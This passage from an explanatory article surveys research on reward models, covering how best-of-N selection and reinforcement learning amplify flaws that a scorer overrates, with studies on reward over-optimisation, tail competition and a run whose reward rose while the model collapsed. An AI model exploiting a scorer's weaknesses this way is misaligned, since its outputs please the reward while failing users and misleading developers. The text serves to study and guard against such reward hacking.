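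Now suppose that the company generates 64 drafts for each question and sends the pupil the one with the highest score. The chance that none of the 64 has the flaw is 0.99^64, or 53%, so 47% of the sets contain at least one flawed draft. Whether it wins depends on how much the scorer overrates it. The last column below assumes that the other drafts' scores follow a bell curve and that the flaw adds three standard deviations:

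| Drafts | Set contains a flawed draft | A flawed draft wins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 4 | 4% | 4% |
| 16 | 15% | 13% |
| 64 | 47% | 37% |
| 256 | 92% | 75% |

Generating more drafts also helps, but the benefit grows slowly. The best of 64 sound drafts scores about 2.3 standard deviations above the average, and the best of 256 about 2.8. Going from 64 drafts to 256 gains half a standard deviation but doubles the chance of sending the pupil a flawed reply. Quality can therefore rise at first and then fall as the number of drafts increases.

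If a flaw appears in 1% of drafts, best-of-N selection leaves that rate unchanged. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring replies more likely with each update, so a flaw that the reward model overrates becomes more common during training.

Researchers call this over-optimisation or reward hacking. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used one large reward model in place of human judges, because human grading of so many responses would have cost too much, and trained smaller reward models on its labels. As they optimised harder against a smaller model, the large model's scores for the resulting responses first rose and then fell. Many later experiments use this design, which is cheap but measures agreement with another reward model rather than with people.

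### Averages and tails

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, explain when the fall happens for problems with a right answer. Best-of-N succeeds if a right answer outscores every wrong one. With two drafts, the scorer's choice matters only when one is right and the other wrong, so going from one draft to two helps if the scorer ranks more than half of such pairs correctly. With hundreds of drafts, the winner comes from the extreme upper end of the scores, so average scores matter much less.

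Suppose that the scores of right and wrong answers both follow bell curves, with averages μ and standard deviations σ. If right answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more, the best wrong answer catches up with the best right one at roughly

N = exp((μ_right − μ_wrong)² / (2(σ_wrong − σ_right)²))

For example, let right answers average 2 points more than wrong ones, with a standard deviation of 1. If the wrong answers have a standard deviation of 1.5, the scorer ranks 87% of right-wrong pairs correctly, and the crossover comes at about 3,000 drafts. If their standard deviation is 1.7, pairwise accuracy is 84% and the crossover comes at about 59. A test of pairwise accuracy would barely distinguish these two scorers, but only the first is safe with a few hundred drafts. (The formula is approximate and ignores how common right answers are.)

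Yano and colleagues used six reward models to score a collection of 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 combinations of a problem and a language model, mostly in mathematics and code. The reward models ranked near the top of RewardBench 2, and four were from Skywork's V2 series. Right answers had the higher average score in about 89% of cases, but wrong answers' scores often had the larger spread. When a reward model picked the highest-scoring of N responses, accuracy on some sets of mathematics problems levelled off or fell as N grew, even though the chance that at least one of the N responses was right kept rising.

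Yano and colleagues also tried to stop generating drafts before accuracy fell. Their method, which needs no labels, fits two bell curves to the scores of the drafts so far, assumes the curve with the higher average represents the right answers, and stops once the estimated crossover has passed. With the reward model most affected by over-optimisation, it saved computing time and improved accuracy on the problem sets where more drafts lowered it. The method can fail when wrong answers score higher on average, and nobody has shown that it works for open-ended writing.

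### Predicting best-of-N results

Benchmark accuracy predicts best-of-N results well when N is moderate and the reward models differ widely in quality. Malik and colleagues generated 16 responses to each prompt in seven sets of tasks, including mathematics, code and factual questions, and used each of 113 reward models to select among them. The correlation between a reward model's average score on RewardBench 2 and the average quality of the responses it selected was 0.87. Accuracy on the benchmark's factuality questions predicted the results best, and accuracy on its mathematics questions predicted results in mathematics and code especially well.

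This is the largest study of its kind, but its 113 models vary widely in quality, so the correlation mostly reflects the difference between poor models and good ones. It is less useful for choosing among the top five. The correlation also applies only to selection from 16 drafts, and the reward models in the tail experiments ranked high on the same benchmark.

How well test accuracy predicts usefulness also depends on the benchmark's design. *RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compared reward models' benchmark rankings with how well the models chose the best of five responses. Its main results include eight reward models that output a single score. Tests that required picking the best of several responses generally predicted this performance better than tests on pairs, and the original RewardBench predicted it poorly.

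For individual users' preferences, *Personalized RewardBench* found a much weaker relationship. Six reward models each chose among 16 responses from a small language model, and a larger language model judged the choices against each user's stated wishes. The rank correlation between benchmark accuracy and the results was 0.26. The correlation was 0.37 when the same six reward models were used to train the small language model by reinforcement learning. Two older personalised benchmarks had correlations between 0.03 and 0.14. The paper calls its benchmark a "faithful predictor" of results in practice, but that claim is too strong for correlations this low.

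### Predicting training results

Malik and colleagues also used 17 reward models to train a language model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, by reinforcement learning. Before this training, the language model averaged 54.1 on nine sets of tasks. RewardBench 2 scores helped to identify reward models that were too weak, but above a fairly low level, higher scores made little difference. Reward models that scored from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similar language models, about as good as a comparison model that averaged 60.3.

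The origin of the reward model mattered more. Results dropped sharply when developers had built the reward model from a different line of models than the one in training, even if it had a top benchmark score. Tulu 3 and Llama 3.1 Instruct share a base model and differ only in their later training, yet Tulu trained badly with reward models built from Llama Instruct. Results also dropped when the reward model had learned from a different set of prompts than the ones used in reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply a leading reward model's recipe to their own language model rather than download the finished reward model.

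Two scorers with almost the same accuracy can have opposite effects on the models they train. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two language models used as judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B. The judges scored 87.9 and 88.5 on RewardBench 2, and were within a point of each other on two other benchmarks. Each judge then supervised the training of the same 8-billion-parameter model. Rewards rose steadily in both runs. The model trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on independent tests, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

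Lai and colleagues looked for an explanation in the reasons the judges wrote before their verdicts. A judge might be right to prefer a comforting reply but give an unsound reason, such as its bullet points rather than its sympathy. On RewardBench 2, 36.7% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts came with unsound reasons, against 20.1% for Qwen3-14B. The explanation is plausible because a model in training can add bullet points without becoming more sympathetic. But comparing two judges can't establish it, since they differ in many other ways. The result also relies on another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, to classify the reasons as sound or unsound.

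### Training that ends with human votes

Frick, Li and colleagues, in *Preference Proxy Evaluations*, had people judge models trained with different reward models. They generated 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and used nine reward models to pick the preferred responses for training. They then trained a separate copy of Llama on each reward model's choices using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from preference pairs without scoring any new responses. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous chatbots, cast 12,190 votes between the resulting models.

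Accuracy on human preference pairs was the best predictor of the votes. The correlation reached 0.80 when Frick and colleagues used each reward model's accuracy in its weaker categories instead of its average accuracy. They suggest that a language model in training can exploit any category in which the reward model is weak. The 0.80 is the highest of many correlations they calculated, so it is probably somewhat too high.

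The predecessors of the two apples models were among the nine. Llama had an Arena score of 1178 before training, 1176 after training with the 8B Skywork model's choices, and 1173 after training with the 27B model's. Neither drop exceeds the margin of error, so the training brought no measurable benefit. Training with the best reward model, Athene-RM-70B, raised the score to 1216, which corresponds to winning about 55% of votes against the original Llama. On difficult prompts, the 27B Skywork model agreed with 56.6% of human votes, while a baseline that favours longer responses agreed with 59.8%.

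DPO gives a language model less opportunity to exploit a reward model than reinforcement learning does. The reward model is used only once, to choose among ordinary responses, and never scores the unusual ones the language model might write later in training. This probably helps explain why accuracy predicted the results better here than in the reinforcement learning experiments.

### Why the spread of scores matters

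A reward model can rank every pair correctly and still train a language model very slowly. In reinforcement learning, each update raises the probability of responses that score above the current average and lowers the probability of those below it. The size of the push depends on the distance from the average. Here are two invented scorers and four equally likely responses:

| Response | Scorer A | Push | Scorer B | Push |
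|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.52 | +0.015 | 0.7 | +0.2 |
| Second | 0.51 | +0.005 | 0.9 | +0.4 |
| Third | 0.50 | −0.005 | 0.3 | −0.2 |
| Worst | 0.49 | −0.015 | 0.1 | −0.4 |

Scorer A ranks all six pairs correctly and scorer B only five. But scorer B pushes the best response up 13 times as hard, so it improves the language model faster, at least at first. Because of its one mistake, though, training with scorer B will eventually favour the second-best response over the best.

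In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of this. The minimum time needed for a given improvement is inversely proportional to the cube root of the variance of the scores, so dividing the variance by 1,000 makes that minimum ten times as long.

Multiplying all of scorer A's scores by 20 would remove the problem in the example, so real reward models need to be put on a common scale before they are compared. The relevant spread is in the scores of responses that the language model is likely to write. A reward model may score sense far above nonsense but give competent answers nearly equal scores. It can therefore suit one language model and not another.

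To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, using ArmoRM in place of human judges. They compared five ordinary reward models with an artificial one that ranked every pair as ArmoRM did but gave scores that were closer together. Training with the artificial model improved the language model more slowly than training with some less accurate reward models. Across all six, the spread of scores had a correlation of 0.83 with the improvement after one pass through the training prompts. Accuracy on the language model's own responses had a correlation of −0.28, though the negative sign was partly due to the artificial model. An average of accuracy and spread predicted the improvement best, with a correlation of 0.94.

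A wide spread of scores is not useful without accuracy either. In a second experiment with four public reward models, training with the one that had the widest spread raised that model's own scores the most, but ArmoRM's scores did not rise to match. Spread makes no difference in best-of-N selection, because only the order of the scores matters. Razin and colleagues note that a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice for this kind of selection.

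*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026), partly by the same researchers, adds that some ranking errors do less harm than others. If a bad response wrongly outscores a good one but both score below the average, training makes both less likely, and the error does little damage. An error can even help when mediocre responses are common and excellent ones rare. Training may then settle on the mediocre responses for a long time, and a scorer that underrates them prevents this.

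They trained four language models with 13 reward models each, again with ArmoRM as the standard. A version of accuracy that ignores the harmless errors usually predicted improvement better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlations were all below 0.4, and some were negative.

### How much a handful of scorers can show

Most of these studies rest on very few scorers. The last column gives a rough 95% interval for each correlation, calculated from the number of scorers with a standard formula:

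| Study | Scorers | Use | Correlation with accuracy | Rough interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malik and colleagues | 113 | Best of 16 | 0.87 | 0.82 to 0.91 |
| Frick and colleagues | 9 | DPO | 0.80 | 0.29 to 0.96 |
| Shang and colleagues | 13 | Reinforcement learning | Below 0.4 | −0.19 to 0.78 (for 0.4) |
| *Personalized RewardBench* | 6 | Best of 16 | 0.26 | −0.70 to 0.88 |
| *Personalized RewardBench* | 6 | Reinforcement learning | 0.37 | −0.63 to 0.91 |
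| Razin and colleagues | 6 | Reinforcement learning | −0.28 | −0.89 to 0.69 |

With only six scorers, the data are compatible with almost any relationship between test accuracy and usefulness. *Personalized RewardBench* defends its rankings by noting that each accuracy comes from roughly a thousand pairs. That makes the six accuracies precise, but it doesn't show whether a seventh reward model would follow the same pattern. The evidence that accuracy predicts usefulness is strong for best-of-N selection with moderate N. For reinforcement learning, the better-supported conclusion is that high accuracy does not guarantee a good result, since a few clear failures are enough to establish that.

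### A trial before relying on a scorer

Benchmark accuracy is good enough for drawing up a shortlist. To choose from it, the tutoring company can run a small best-of-N trial:

1. Draw about 230 new questions at random and generate 64 drafts for each with the language model that pupils will use.
2. Score every draft. For N = 1, 4, 16 and 64, keep the highest-scoring of the first N drafts.
3. Check the final answers against known results. For qualities such as clarity, ask people who can't see the scores or the value of N.
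4. Plot the results against N. Add a simple rule, such as choosing the longest draft, and the share of questions with at least one right draft.
5. Read the wrong drafts with the highest scores.

The formula for paired comparisons gives the number of questions needed. If exactly one of two selection methods gets the right answer on 30% of questions, about 230 questions give 80% power to detect a 10-point difference in accuracy. People need to grade at most four drafts per question, however many the model generates.

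The share of questions with at least one right draft limits how often any scorer can choose a right one. If that share is 95% and the scorer chooses correctly on 70% of questions, a better scorer would help more than extra drafts. If accuracy falls as the number of drafts per question rises from 16 to 64, the company should use 16 or fewer and confirm that choice on new questions. Reading the highest-scoring wrong drafts is also a spot check, but the scores determine which cases people see, so it is a good way to find a flaw that the scorer rewards.

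A company that plans to use the scorer for reinforcement learning also needs a short training run, because best-of-N can't show what happens once the language model starts to change. It should train the language model it intends to use, save copies at regular intervals, and have people or checkable answers grade each copy. Results vary between runs, so two or three repeats are worthwhile. The company can't rely on the reward to detect trouble, because the reward rose throughout the run that collapsed under RRM-32B.

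The graders must also be independent of the scorer. ArmoRM would be a poor grader for a language model trained with either of the apples models, because it labelled most of the pairs those two models were trained on and may make the same mistakes.
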